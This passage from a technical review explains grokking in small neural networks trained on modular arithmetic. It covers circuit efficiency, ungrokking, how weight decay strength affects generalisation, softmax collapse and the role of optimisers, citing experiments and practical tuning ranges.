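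The measurements varied widely between seeds, and the most efficient memorising networks were more efficient than some of the generalising ones. One likely reason is that networks learn different versions of the rule, using different key frequencies, and some frequencies may produce larger logits than others for the same norm. The critical dataset size would then differ between runs.

### Taking examples away

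If a network keeps the rule only because memorising the pairs would take larger weights, it should lose the rule when it has few enough pairs to memorise. Varma and colleagues call this loss ungrokking. They trained networks on the complete table and then continued training on a small part of it. For addition, they used seven sizes of the smaller dataset, from 390 to 1,494 pairs, each about 25% larger than the last, with ten seeds per size.

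Accuracy on the removed pairs fell from 100% to nearly zero on the smallest sets, while training accuracy stayed at 100%, and the networks kept the rule on the largest sets. The switch between these outcomes happened within a narrow range of sizes, consistent with the second prediction. Networks retrained on about 800 to 1,000 pairs ended with accuracies of around 70%. Nine other tasks from modular arithmetic and permutation groups also showed clear ungrokking.

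Networks often lose old skills when they train on new material, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Here, however, the second phase contained only pairs that the network had already seen and could answer, so nothing in the data contradicted the rule.

The third prediction is that the strength of weight decay doesn't affect the dataset size at which ungrokking happens, because changing it scales the penalty on parameter norm equally for both circuits. For addition and most of the other tasks, the curves of final accuracy against dataset size overlapped almost perfectly across different strengths of weight decay. The strength can still affect how long the transition takes.

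Ungrokking is the strongest evidence for the theory because several rival explanations predict the opposite. If grokking is late because a good internal representation is hard to find, a network that already has one should keep it. Another proposal is that training wanders at random among solutions that fit the data. Varma and colleagues point out that this wandering should either stop at the rule, which would prevent ungrokking, or eventually lead away from it even when the data stay the same. They often trained networks for much longer than grokking took and did not see them leave the rule on unchanged data. A third proposal, that sudden spikes in the loss trigger grokking, makes no prediction about ungrokking.

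### Networks that stop halfway

Near the critical dataset size, neither circuit has much of an advantage. Under the theory, training could produce either one of them or a mixture that gives correct answers for only some unseen pairs. The fourth prediction is that mixtures do occur, so some networks generalise late and only partly. Varma and colleagues call this semi-grokking.

Semi-grokking is hard to observe because networks take extremely long to generalise from so few pairs, accuracy is very sensitive to the balance between the circuits, and the critical size varies with the seed. Varma and colleagues therefore trained ten seeds at each of 20 sizes from 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, slightly above their estimate of the typical critical size, and hoped that chance would balance the circuits in some runs. At least 6 of the 200 runs showed clear semi-grokking at the end of training, including one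 that finished at 83% test accuracy.

Some of those six may have been partway through a slow search rather than at a stable balance. In one run on 1,532 pairs, test accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. The parameter norm then dropped suddenly and accuracy rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues suspect that training had found a more efficient version of the rule, and guess that many of the semi-grokking runs would also have generalised fully with more time.

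The threshold also differed between the two experiments. A network that started from random parameters needed about 2,000 pairs to reach 70% accuracy, more than twice as many as the retrained networks. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical dataset size is "an oversimplified concept", because a network's starting parameters affect which circuits it learns.

On small datasets, networks that started with the rule always ended with a lower training loss than networks that started from random parameters, so the random starts had missed a better solution. This explains some of the gap, because a network that memorises 1,200 pairs from scratch may not have found the rule, even if the rule would give a lower training loss. Ungrokking is better evidence about which solution has the lower loss, since the network already has the rule and then loses it.

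### How the threshold moves with width

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* has no experiment on network size. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, by Huang, Hu and colleagues, supplies one. They trained one-layer transformers of seven widths from 32 to 64 on 2,000 to 4,000 addition pairs at p = 113, with 11 seeds per combination. All of them memorised their training pairs within a few epochs. Wider networks then needed fewer pairs to generalise:

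| Study | Width | Start | Result | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Unified View* | 32 | Random | Nearly 100% | 4,000 |
| *Unified View* | 64 | Random | Nearly 100% | 3,000 |
| Varma and colleagues | 128 | Random | About 70% | About 2,000 |
| Varma and colleagues | 128 | Has the rule | About 70% | 800–1,000 |

Huang and colleagues treat 4,000 and 3,000 as critical dataset sizes, but they infer these sizes from final accuracy and do not measure the efficiency of either circuit. Their results show that narrow networks need more data to learn the rule. This could be because the rule is less efficient in a narrow network or because it is harder to find. They also report that semi-grokking occurs over a range of about 1,000 pairs at every width. They base that range on accuracies averaged over seeds, and an average of 50% can mean that half the networks generalised fully and the rest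 not at all.

Width also limits how much a network can store. Huang and colleagues measured this by assigning random answers to the whole table, with the same answer for a + b and b + a, and found that wider networks memorised more pairs. Combining the two trends, they predicted that on a small training set, accuracy should rise with width, fall and then rise again, a pattern called double descent. A very narrow network cannot store every answer, so it can lower its training loss further only by learning part of the rule. A somewhat wider network can store every answer without learning the rule. For an even wider network, the same training set is large enough to favour the rule over memorising.

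With 2,600 training pairs, held-out accuracy rose with width among the narrowest networks, dropped to zero at widths from 24 to 40, and partly recovered in wider ones. The drop shrank to a dip between widths 28 and 36 with 3,000 pairs and disappeared with 4,000 or more. On the harder task (a + b)² mod 113, the drop to zero also occurred with 3,000 pairs. Among networks that generalised, the parameter norm rose in those of width 8, which could fit the data only by learning the rule, and fell in those of width 64, which had already memorised the data.

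In a final experiment, Huang and colleagues made part of the task impossible to generalise. They mixed 3,000 addition pairs with 3,000 to 6,000 subtraction pairs whose answers were random. The operation sign distinguished the two tasks, so no input belonged to both. Networks now had to be about 1,570 times larger to generalise on addition. The number of random answers made little difference. These results use the best of three runs per setting.

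Parameter norm alone does not obviously explain this. Storing the random subtraction answers adds to the norm either way, but replacing the stored addition answers with the rule should still reduce it. Interference between the two tasks is a better explanation. Huang and colleagues found that dividing the layer of neurons into one part for addition and another for the random answers allowed networks to be much smaller. Varma and colleagues had listed interference between circuits among the constraints their theory leaves out.

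### Cost, speed and the difficulty of the rule

More data makes memorising slower as well as more expensive. Song and Ye measured how many passes through the training set their transformers needed to store random answers, and fitted

passes ≈ 12 × e^(11.1 f)

where f is the share of the network's capacity that the answers fill. Filling a tenth of it takes about 37 passes, and filling half takes about 3,100. Enough extra data can therefore remove the third condition, and with it the delay. Song and Ye's explanation does not refer to which solution is cheaper in the end, so the two accounts answer different questions. Speed decides whether there is a delay, while efficiency decides whether a network that has memorised will later change over.

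The theory can also be tested on a task where generalising does not lower the norm. In sparse parity, the network receives a string of bits and must output whether the number of ones in a few fixed positions is odd. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports that all 15 networks trained on this task generalised no later than they memorised, and that their final norm was 1.6 to 2 times their norm at memorisation. On modular multiplication, where the norm fell steeply after memorisation, all 20 networks grokked. These results fit the theory but do not isolate the effect of efficiency, because the parity networks also learned the generalising circuit quickly.

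The complexity of the rule matters as much as the size of the list. Ootani also trained the small transformer from the seed experiments on ab + cd for four digits, with several moduli, and attributes the resulting thresholds to the critical dataset size. With modulus 7, all three runs generalised from 10% of the 10,000 possible inputs. With modulus 10, none of five did, and it took 40% for all five to succeed. Storing an answer takes 3.3 bits with modulus 10, compared with 2.8 bits with modulus 7, which should discourage memorising, so the rule must have become more complex or harder to find. Part of the reason may be that modulo 7 the digits 7, 8 and 9 count as 0, 1 and 2, so the same number of examples covers more of the distinct cases.

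A rule can also disappear when nobody removes any data. *Natural Ungrokking* (Li and Sreedhar, 2026) describes a small language model that learned to continue "Sue cried because" with "she". It scored 94% on held-out sentences of this type by step 925, but close to zero by step 3,500 of the same run. The model had replaced the rule with a competing pattern, the more frequent pronoun "he", rather than with a memorised list. As in the arithmetic networks, losing the rule was easier than gaining it. Turning supporting examples into counterexamples destroyed the rule in a model that would have kept it, but adding supporting examples to the training text of the model that lost the rule did not reliably restore it.

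### What the theory does not explain

Varma and colleagues say they cannot explain why the time to grok rises so steeply as the dataset shrinks. Their theory suggests some slowing, because switching to the rule saves less near the critical size, but it gives no formula for the time. It also does not predict which version of the rule a given seed will produce, so it cannot predict where the threshold lies for a particular network. Mohamadi and colleagues attribute the delay to the move from lazy to rich training, which concerns how a network finds the rule and could operate alongside efficiency.

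The theory also assumes that no circuit falls between memorising answers and computing them with a rule. This is reasonable for modular addition, where researchers see a sudden change from one to the other. Varma and colleagues expect a smaller gap between the two in realistic tasks, where a network combines many circuits with a wide range of speeds and efficiencies.

They name the reliance on weight decay as the biggest limitation, since grokking also occurs without it. They suspect that gradient descent also has a built-in preference for efficient circuits, which adds to the effect of weight decay. But *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports that networks that had generalised lost the ability after very long training without weight decay, even though their dataset had not been reduced. A constant preference for the more efficient circuit does not explain this, because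 neither the dataset nor how efficiently a network could memorise it had changed.

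## Weight decay and how much of it to use

Once a network fits its training pairs, the training loss is close to zero and hardly changes the parameters, but weight decay keeps shrinking them at the same rate. With AdamW at a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, a parameter halves in 693 steps if the loss does not counteract the decay. The loss counteracts it only for parameters that the training answers depend on.

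### How decay moves a network to a cheaper solution

Suppose a logit is 3u + v, where u and v are parameters, and it has to equal 3. Training has found u = 0 and v = 3.

1. Weight decay takes 1% off v, and the logit drops to 2.97.
2. The loss pushes both parameters up. It pushes u three times as hard, because u has three times the effect on the logit.
3. The logit returns to 3 with u = 0.009 and v = 2.973. Nine-tenths of the repair came from u.

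Repeating these steps leads to u = 0.9 and v = 0.3, where the two pushes cancel. The norm has fallen from 3 to 0.95, but the logit has stayed at almost exactly 3, so the change would not show up in training accuracy. In Varma and colleagues' terms, v belongs to an inefficient circuit and u to an efficient one.

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove a general version of this for very weak decay. The parameters first follow the path they would take without decay, until the gradient of the loss is close to zero. After a time proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the strength of the decay, they start to drift towards solutions with a smaller norm, without raising the loss. The proof assumes training in infinitely small steps, a reasonably smooth loss, and parameters that would settle at finite values without decay. Cross-entropy breaks the last assumption,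 because a network that fits its training pairs can always lower its loss further by enlarging its logits. The theorem does not establish whether the solution with the smaller norm generalises.

In practice the two stages overlap. He et al. trained a two-layer network on 75% of the table for p = 23 with a weight decay of 2. While the network memorised, all the frequencies in each neuron grew, at different rates. Weight decay then removed the weaker frequencies, and the held-out loss dropped sharply. The parameter norm kept rising because the dominant frequency was still growing, so a rising norm does not prove that decay has had no effect. Decay became the main influence only after about step 10,000.

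### Runs with and without decay

Power and colleagues compared weight decay with other ways of training on S₅, the table for combining rearrangements of five items. They gave each network 100,000 steps and averaged results over three seeds for each training fraction. The alternatives included dropout, noise added to the weights or the updates, larger and smaller learning rates, and using the whole training set at every step. Adding weight decay more than halved the number of examples needed to generalise, compared with most of the alternatives.

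One variant of weight decay pulled the parameters towards their random starting values instead of towards zero. It also helped, but less than ordinary decay. Power and colleagues conclude that weight decay's advantage comes partly, but not entirely, from near-zero weights suiting these tasks. Pulling towards the starting values also removes changes that aren't needed to fit the training answers, which may explain some of the rest.

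In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) trained two-layer transformers on 40% of the modular addition table for p = 97, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001. Without weight decay, some seeds needed more than 500,000 steps to generalise. The networks reached 99% held-out accuracy after an average of 3,398 steps with a weight decay of 1, and 1,528 steps with a weight decay of 2. All these networks also had dropout, so the comparison shows the effect of adding weight decay to another regulariser.

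The paper's statement that every run with weight decay generalised within 6,000 steps applies only to decays of 1 and 2 in the standard network. A later sweep added decays of 0.25 and 0.5, and the paper's counts of successful runs imply that at most one of those 16 runs generalised within the step limit. They probably just needed more time. Doubling the decay from 1 to 2 slightly more than halved the time to generalise, and if the same pattern held at weaker decays, runs would generalise at about 6,800 steps with a decay of 0.5 and 13,600 with 0.25.

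Stronger decay did not help every network. The table gives the average held-out accuracy at the end of training for three sizes:

| Network | No decay | Decay 1 | Decay 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, width 64 | 34% | 81% | 17% |
| 2 layers, width 128 | 33% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 3 layers, width 256 | 22% | 61% | 53% |

The small and large networks had five seeds at each positive weight decay and two without decay, so an average of 61% could mean that three runs generalised and two did not. Mirror pairs alone could give a score of about 40%, so the 33% without decay is not evidence of a partly learned rule either.

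### Why decay speeds up learning and then prevents it

*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) explains how weight decay can lead a network to learn the rule, and how stronger weight decay can prevent it from doing so. The theory applies to two-layer ReLU networks without biases, trained to minimise squared error, the squared difference between each output and its target.

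With squared error, weight decay leaves every output slightly short of its target. The shortfall differs between patterns of outputs, such as waves at different frequencies. A pattern's strength, Λ, measures how easily small changes in the parameters can adjust the outputs along it. If Λ stays fixed, the share of the pattern still missing after fitting is

2λ / (Λ + 2λ)

With Λ = 98λ this is 2%, and with Λ = 2λ it is half. A network that has only just fitted its training pairs represents the waves of the addition rule weakly, so a large share of them is still missing. This remaining error continues to train the network and strengthens the features that produce those waves:

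rate of change of Λ = 2λ × [ ay / (Λ + 2λ) − Λ ]

Here y is the size of the wave in the correct answers, and a measures how much the remaining error strengthens the features. The first term in the brackets is growth, and the second is shrinkage from weight decay. Because λ multiplies both terms, Λ changes at a speed proportional to the weight decay, at least when the decay is weak. The delay in training steps is therefore proportional to 1/(learning rate × weight decay).

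Growth stops when the two terms cancel, at

Λ = √(λ² + ay) − λ

With ay = 1, this limit is 0.90 for λ = 0.1, 0.41 for λ = 1 and 0.10 for λ = 5. If the held-out answers became correct only at Λ = 0.3, λ = 5 would prevent generalisation however long training lasted. Even stronger decay would prevent the network from fitting the training pairs.

The derivation follows a single wave, ignores its interaction with others, and assumes that a is positive and roughly constant. Pracher and colleagues infer the sign of a from how the features develop in trained networks, rather than deriving it from the task.

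### A map of 7,560 runs

To test these predictions, Pracher and colleagues trained a network of 256 neurons on 368 of the 529 pairs for p = 23. They combined 84 learning rates with 90 weight decay strengths. Every run used the same seed for the starting parameters and lasted 24,000 steps. They then sorted the runs by whether their training and held-out accuracy ended above 90%. Four examples show the possible outcomes, where total decay is the learning rate times the weight decay times the number of steps.

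| Outcome | Learning rate | Weight decay | Total decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising: only training accuracy above 90% | 0.87 | 0.000033 | 0.7 |
| Grokking: both above 90% | 2.36 | 0.00012 | 6.7 |
| Forgetting: training accuracy passed 90% but fell back | 1.43 | 0.0012 | 43 |
| No fitting: training accuracy never passed 90% | 28.7 | 0.00019 | 131 |

The grokking run reached 90% held-out accuracy at step 8,300. In the forgetting run, training accuracy peaked at 94.8% and ended at 20.4%. The last run failed because its learning rate was too high for stable training, not because of its weight decay.

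At weak decay, the boundary between memorising and grokking lay where the learning rate times the weight decay was about 0.00011, or a total decay of 2.6 over the run. In a second map of 1,890 small transformers, the boundary was at a total decay of about 1.0. On both maps, roughly doubling the learning rate could offset halving the weight decay.

The range of useful decays depends on the other settings. On the first map, at a learning rate of 1, it ran from about 0.00011 to 0.0007, a sixfold range. At a learning rate of 5, the lower end fell to about 0.00002 and the range widened to about 32-fold. More training steps should also reduce the lower end. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* reports a narrow "Goldilocks" range of decay in which grokking occurs. That range may be narrow partly because the study limited the number of training steps.

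The map supports the predicted shape of the boundaries better than it supports the proposed mechanism. Pracher and colleagues chose the theory's constants to match the observed boundary and did not measure them inside the networks. The fitted curve also puts the wave's starting strength only 0.03% below the strength needed to generalise, so the curve cannot give a realistic estimate of how much the features grow. Pracher and colleagues acknowledge that linear models with fixed features can show the same relation between delay and weight decay.

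Another problem is that 115 of the 161 held-out pairs have their mirror image in the training set, so a network could score about 71% by memorising the training pairs and ignoring the order of the numbers. It must learn more than this to reach the 90% threshold. But the test of how delay depends on decay uses the first step at which held-out accuracy reaches 10%, a level a network could reach in the same way. The transformer test avoids this by using an 80% threshold.

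A separate experiment gives better evidence that features matter. At p = 97, with mirror pairs kept together, Pracher and colleagues trained 40 pairs of networks with matching data and starting parameters. For the first 3,000 steps, one network in each pair had an extra penalty that pushed its features towards those of a trained network. The penalised networks reached 50% held-out accuracy after about 13,500 steps on average, compared with 20,200 for the others, so improving the features early shortened the delay.

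### Speed and end point

Power and colleagues found that weight decay greatly reduced the data needed to generalise. Varma and colleagues found that the strength of the decay did not change the dataset size at which retrained networks lose the rule. Both results can hold because the first depends on how quickly a network finds the rule, and the second on which solution it ends up with.

Power and colleagues trained networks from random parameters for at most 100,000 steps, so faster learning let networks with less data finish in time. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, networks with a decay of 1 generalised about 150 times faster than the slowest seeds without decay. Training time on the S₅ table rose as the data shrank, and at that rate a 150-fold speed-up would make up for 12 to 15 percentage points less data. This estimate combines two different tasks, so it shows only that speed alone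 could have a large effect on the data needed.

Varma and colleagues instead began with networks that had already learned the rule, so the speed of finding it did not matter. They also compared different positive strengths of decay, which do not change the ranking of the two circuits, while Power and colleagues compared decay with none. Without decay there is no penalty to favour the rule, so any bias towards it has to come from something else. Adding decay can therefore change which solution the network ends up with, as well as how quickly it gets there.

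The ranking argument also requires that the network can still fit its training pairs. If decay is too strong for that, it changes the end point of training regardless of the amount of data. Within these limits, a fairer test of how much data a network needs would train for longer at weaker decay settings, so that every positive strength applies the same total decay.

### Why the cheapest solution consists of waves

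Weight decay favours sines and cosines through the margin, which is the gap between the right answer's logit and the highest wrong one. The cross-entropy on a pair is roughly e^(−margin) when the margin is large. The network with the largest margin for its norm therefore needs the smallest parameters to reach any given cross-entropy, so it has the lowest total loss when decay is very weak.

Morwani and colleagues (2023) studied which solutions to modular addition have the largest margin. He and colleagues point out that this analysis used a non-standard penalty, the ℓ2,3 norm, which adds up the cubes of the neurons' norms. One can show why waves give the largest margin under this penalty when the neurons square their inputs and the network trains on the complete addition table.

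Let a neuron have input weights u(a) and v(b) and output weights w(c), which average zero. It adds (u(a) + v(b))² × w(a+b) to the right answer's logit. Averaged over the whole table, the terms with u(a)² and v(b)² vanish, and only 2u(a)v(b)w(a+b) remains. Now write each list of weights as a sum of waves, with sizes A, B and C and phases φ, χ and ψ at each frequency. Products of waves with different frequencies average to zero, which leaves

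½ × sum over frequencies of A × B × C × cos(φ + χ − ψ)

The neuron's squared norm is proportional to the sum of A² + B² + C² over the frequencies. Suppose a neuron has A = B = C = 1 at a single frequency. If it splits the same squared norm evenly between two frequencies, each size falls to 0.71 and each product ABC to 0.35, so the products add up to 0.71 instead of 1. With 11 frequencies, they add up to 0.30. The best neuron therefore has one frequency, equal sizes, and an output phase equal to the sum of its input phases, much like the neurons researchers find in trained two-layer networks.

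This maximises the average gap between the right and wrong logits, but the margin depends on the smallest gap. Neurons that cover every frequency equally, with evenly spread phases, can make all the gaps the same. The smallest gap then equals the average, so no network with the same ℓ2,3 norm can have a larger margin.

The choice of penalty matters because ordinary weight decay could lead to a few large neurons, which are worse at cancelling each other's noise. Doubling all the weights of one neuron multiplies its output by 8, so it can replace eight identical neurons. The ℓ2,3 penalty is the same for both options, but ordinary weight decay penalises the doubled neuron half as much as the eight small ones. The argument also implies that a network uses every frequency, whereas the transformers that Nanda and colleagues examined used only three to five of 56. Because the argument assumes the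 complete table, it does not show that waves have the largest margin on a small training set, where a stored list may have a lower penalty.

A largest-margin argument does not explain the delay either. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu and colleagues, 2024) addresses the delay for homogeneous networks, whose outputs grow as a fixed power of their parameters. As Pracher and colleagues summarise it, the proof shows that training favours one kind of solution early on, when the network behaves like a kernel method with fixed features, and a different kind later, under weight decay. Wang and colleagues describe the late phase as reducing the norm among solutions with zero training loss. The early solution fits the training pairs, but a kernel method needs a constant share of the table to learn addition, as Mohamadi and colleagues showed for squared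 error. If the weights start α times too large, decay of strength λ alone takes log(α)/λ time to shrink them to the right size, so weaker decay prolongs the early phase.

Biases, layer normalisation and standard attention usually break the proofs' assumption of homogeneity. Pracher and colleagues' transformers still showed the predicted relation between delay and weight decay, so it may hold beyond the cases the proofs cover.

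### Choosing a value

For a small transformer trained with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 1 is a reasonable start. The total decay needed (learning rate × weight decay × number of steps) seems to rise steeply as the training data shrinks. At these settings, networks generalised after a total decay of about 3.4 when trained on 40% of the addition table (Wang and colleagues), 10 on 30% (Nanda and colleagues) and 54 on 20% (*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*). The networks also differed in size and design, so these figures give only a rough idea of how long to train.

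Kataria's scaling law suggests allowing some extra time when lowering the learning rate or raising the decay. Under this law, doubling the decay cuts the time by 36%, compared with the 50% that the spectral theory predicts.

*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) summarises the two ways to miss the useful range. With too little decay, the network fits its training data but test accuracy stays low. With too much, the pressure towards small weights stops it from forming the representation it needs. In a real run, the training accuracy is usually the quickest way to tell them apart:

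| Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays near 100% | Low, total decay still small | Too little decay or too few steps | Train longer, or double the decay |
| Stays near 100% | Low despite a large total decay | Too few examples, or decay slightly too strong | Halve the decay once, then add data |
| Never reaches 99%, or reaches it and falls | Low | Too much decay, or an unstable learning rate | Halve the decay, then lower the learning rate |

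"Low" includes accuracies up to the share of held-out pairs whose mirror is in the training set. The second row is the hardest to interpret, but decay is the less likely cause. On Pracher and colleagues' map, the estimated upper limit for generalising was a decay of 0.0007 and the upper limit for fitting was 0.00084, so only the narrow range between them would let a network memorise without ever finding the rule.

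A weight decay that works for one network may fail in another, as a decay of 2 did in Wang and colleagues' small transformer. After a change of width, depth or optimiser, it is safer to repeat a short sweep in factors of two, with several seeds at each value and enough training steps for the weakest setting to reach the same total decay as the strongest.

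## Incentives other than weight decay

In Power and colleagues' division run, the network went from memorising its training equations to learning the rule without weight decay. Something else must have kept changing the network after it had fitted those equations. Researchers have looked for the cause in the size of the starting weights, how a network's features develop, the optimiser and the loss. They have also asked why so many other runs without weight decay never get past memorising.

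### Large starting weights

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attribute the delay to initial weights that are too large. They trained networks at a series of fixed parameter norms by rescaling the weights after every step. Training loss was high at small norms and close to zero above a certain norm. Test loss was lowest near one norm and rose on both sides of it. A network that starts above this best norm can therefore fit its training data at once, but it generalises only when something shrinks its weights. Weight decay of strength λ, acting alone, again takes log(α)/λ time to shrink them to the best norm, where α is the starting norm divided by the best norm.

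*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* has a similar formula, but uses the norm at memorisation instead of the starting norm. In its experiments on modular addition and multiplication, the delay grew in proportion to the logarithm of the norm ratio, as the formula predicts.

Liu and colleagues tested the idea on networks trained to imitate another network from 100 examples. Without weight decay, networks whose starting weights were twice the usual size fitted these examples but did not generalise. They generalised late with weak decay and sooner with strong decay. Networks that started at half the usual size generalised quickly at every weight decay setting. Enlarging the starting weights also produced grokking on handwritten digits, with 1,000 training images instead of the usual 60,000.

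On modular addition, generalisation is delayed even with ordinary starting weights. Liu and colleagues argue that this happens because the best weight norm depends on how the network represents numbers. The later layers have to learn roughly p² pairs separately when the representation is disordered, but only about p cases when it is well ordered. An ordinary starting norm suits the disordered representation but is too large for the ordered one. Holding the norm at a small value throughout training nearly eliminated the delay.

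This explains why generalisation comes late better than it explains why generalisation happens at all. Without weight decay, networks with large starting weights usually continued to memorise. The exception was an experiment on predicting a molecular property, where test loss fell late even without decay. Liu and colleagues infer that some other, implicit pressure caused the fall.

### From fixed features to learned ones

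Large weights also let a network fit its data without changing its features much. Suppose the output is u × v and training has to raise it by 1. If u and v both start at 10, each needs to grow by only 0.5%. If both start at 0.1, each has to grow tenfold. The first case resembles lazy training and the second rich training.

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Tanishq Kumar and colleagues (2023) proposed that a network groks when it moves from lazy training, in which it fits the training data with nearly fixed features, to rich training, in which it learns better features and generalises. They observed this without regularisation in shallow networks trained on squared error. The proposal is consistent with a proof by Mohamadi and colleagues that a lazy network needs a constant fraction of the modular addition table to reach a low squared error.

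However, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalise in the same settings. They also note that the proposal doesn't explain why networks trained on cross-entropy so often need weight decay to leave the lazy stage. Delay can also occur without learning new features, since Levi, Beck and Bar-Sinai describe grokking in linear models, whose features cannot change.

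### When the loss rounds to zero

Once a network has fitted its training pairs, it can keep lowering its cross-entropy by scaling up its logits, usually through larger weights, without changing its predictions. Prieto and colleagues base their own explanation on this. After their networks had memorised, the updates pointed increasingly in the direction of the existing weights, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layers (1 would mean identical directions).

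This growth eventually exceeds the computer's precision. To calculate the loss, the computer adds 1 for the right answer and e^(−lead) for each wrong answer, where the lead is how far the wrong answer's logit lies below the right one's. Ordinary 32-bit numbers have about seven decimal digits, so adding a small enough term to 1 leaves exactly 1. With p = 113, this happens at a lead of about 17 to 21, depending on the order of addition. The computed loss is then zero, and so is the gradient for the right answer's logit. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

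They trained plain networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. In runs where generalisation began, it stopped when softmax collapse set in. Using 64-bit numbers in the loss delayed the collapse, while smaller training sets brought it forward. When they trained on 40% of the addition table, the collapse came before test accuracy had risen, and 64-bit numbers did not help enough. When they manually set the right answers' gradients to zero, generalisation stopped in much the same way.

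They then replaced the exponential in the loss with StableMax, which equals x + 1 when the logit x is positive and 1/(1 − x) when it is negative. The networks now generalised from 40% of the table without weight decay, even though their parameter norm rose substantially.

Besides preventing rounding errors, StableMax keeps a strong incentive to change the network even when its answers are already confident and correct. Suppose the right logit is 20 and the other 112 are −20. The ordinary loss is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, but the StableMax loss is 0.23. The comparison between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers isolates the effect of rounding better. It shows that rounding can cut generalisation short, but not that rounding alone kept the networks with 40% of the table from generalising.

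A further experiment removed the incentive to scale up. If θ is the list of weights and g the gradient, the optimiser ⊥Grad uses only

g − (θ·g / θ·θ) θ

which is the part of the gradient at right angles to the weights. With this change, a transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without weight decay or a separate memorising phase. Scaling up the logits therefore seems to account for much of the delay as well as the eventual stall.

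The encoding of the input numbers also matters. Prieto and colleagues replaced the usual 113-digit codes with random 14-digit binary codes, which made the pairs harder to memorise. Training and test accuracy then rose together without regularisation.

Rounding errors explain why a network stops learning, but not what moves it towards the rule before that. The cross-entropy loss is the most likely candidate. For ReLU networks without biases, Lyu and Li (2020) proved that gradient descent keeps increasing the margin relative to the parameter norm after the network has fitted its data. In Morwani and colleagues' analysis, the networks with the largest margin use sines and cosines, although the analysis assumes the full table and measures parameter size differently. The loss may therefore have weakly pushed the division run towards the rule even without weight decay, but neither proof covers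 a transformer trained with Adam.

### Slingshots

Some optimisers make training unstable after a network has fitted its data. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak and colleagues (2022) described networks that alternate between stable and unstable phases, and suggested that these "slingshots" help the networks generalise without weight decay.

Adam, the optimiser behind AdamW, can produce such jolts because it divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients. If the gradients have been tiny for a long time and then stay large for ten steps, an update reaches about 6.5 times its normal size at Adam's default settings, which average squared gradients over roughly 1,000 steps. Power and colleagues averaged over 50 steps, which reduces the factor to 1.5.

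Nanda and colleagues traced slingshots to rounding errors much like those in softmax collapse. Prieto and colleagues suggest that slingshots may stop a network from collapsing completely, giving it more time to find the rule.

The instability does not guarantee generalisation. In *Directions That Don't Drift*, Guerrero (2026) trained transformers on 40% of the table for p = 97 and saw training accuracy fall repeatedly from nearly 100% to about 1%. These collapses happened at every strength of weight decay he tried, including a run at 0.3 that never generalised. They also persisted with the shorter average, so the sum above cannot fully explain them.

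They also make final accuracies unreliable. In Guerrero's first comparison, a network with constrained attention ended at 97.0% and an ordinary one at 61.1%. When he repeated the ordinary run with the same settings and seed, it ended at 97.3%.

### Generalising while the norm rises

*When Data Falls Short* argues against explaining generalisation by shrinking weights, citing runs in which the weight norm rose. A one-layer transformer, the teacher, first learned addition modulo 113 from 35% of the table. A second transformer, the student, then learned addition modulo 107, partly from the right answers and partly by matching the teacher's output probabilities. With 20% of the table, transformers without a teacher failed to generalise in 30,000 epochs, while students generalised quickly. Students trained without weight decay also generalised quickly, even though their norm kept rising.

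This refutes the claim that a network's norm has to fall for it to generalise, but it doesn't refute circuit efficiency, which compares logits at a given norm. If a network's norm doubles from 10 to 20 while its typical logit rises from 5 to 50, its logits have grown relative to its norm. Varma and colleagues' theory also assumes weight decay, so a run without decay doesn't test its main prediction.

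The networks whose norms rose were all students trained with a teacher. Without a teacher or weight decay, the transformers did not generalise within 15,000 epochs, even when trained on 30% of the table. Prieto and colleagues' StableMax runs are therefore better evidence that a network can learn the rule without a teacher while its norm grows.

The students' results are consistent with a critical dataset size. A teacher supplies a list of probabilities for each pair, while an ordinary label gives one answer, so 20% of the table with a teacher contains more information than 20% without one. The team found that teachers also helped when a larger transformer had to learn both moduli. It failed when trained on the right answers if either dataset was too small, but when trained only on the outputs of two networks that had already generalised, it learned both moduli with 25% of the modulo-107 table,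 though not perfectly.

### Learning rules that keep unneeded weight

Other experiments change the learning rule, which is how a network turns its errors into updates. *Grokking Can Be Steered* compared such rules on addition modulo 31. Networks fitted the training pairs under every rule, but some then stayed near zero test accuracy for 15,000 epochs.

Ordinary backpropagation led to grokking with nine different optimisers. Feedback alignment, which sends errors back through fixed random weights instead of the network's own, led only to memorising. Sign-SGD, which keeps only the sign of each gradient component, did the same.

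Three rules built for the experiment help explain the difference. Each adds a disturbance at right angles to the true gradient. Networks generalised if the disturbance was new at every step, or if it faded as the training loss fell, but not if it stayed the same throughout.

Weight decay normally removes weight in directions that do not affect the training answers, but a constant disturbance can keep adding it back. In a simple model where decay removes a thousandth of the weight at each step, a constant disturbance of size 1 builds up to 1,000, while one whose sign is random at each step builds up to only about 22 because most of it cancels.

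The measurements match this account. Across nine configurations with three seeds each, the weight left in these directions averaged 5.3 to 8.5 under rules that led to grokking and 26 to 135 under the others. But among runs with the same rule, the amount of weight left did not predict the outcome, so this weight is unlikely to be the only cause. The optimiser Nero also led to grokking without weight decay, although it limits the weights in another way.

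### Attention weights that decay cannot shrink

Guerrero's main grokking experiment tested whether weight decay has to act on the whole network. He forced the columns of the attention weights that determine how much each position attends to the others to keep length 1 and stay at right angles, so decay could not shrink them. Weight decay still acted on the embeddings, neurons and output weights, at a strength of 1.

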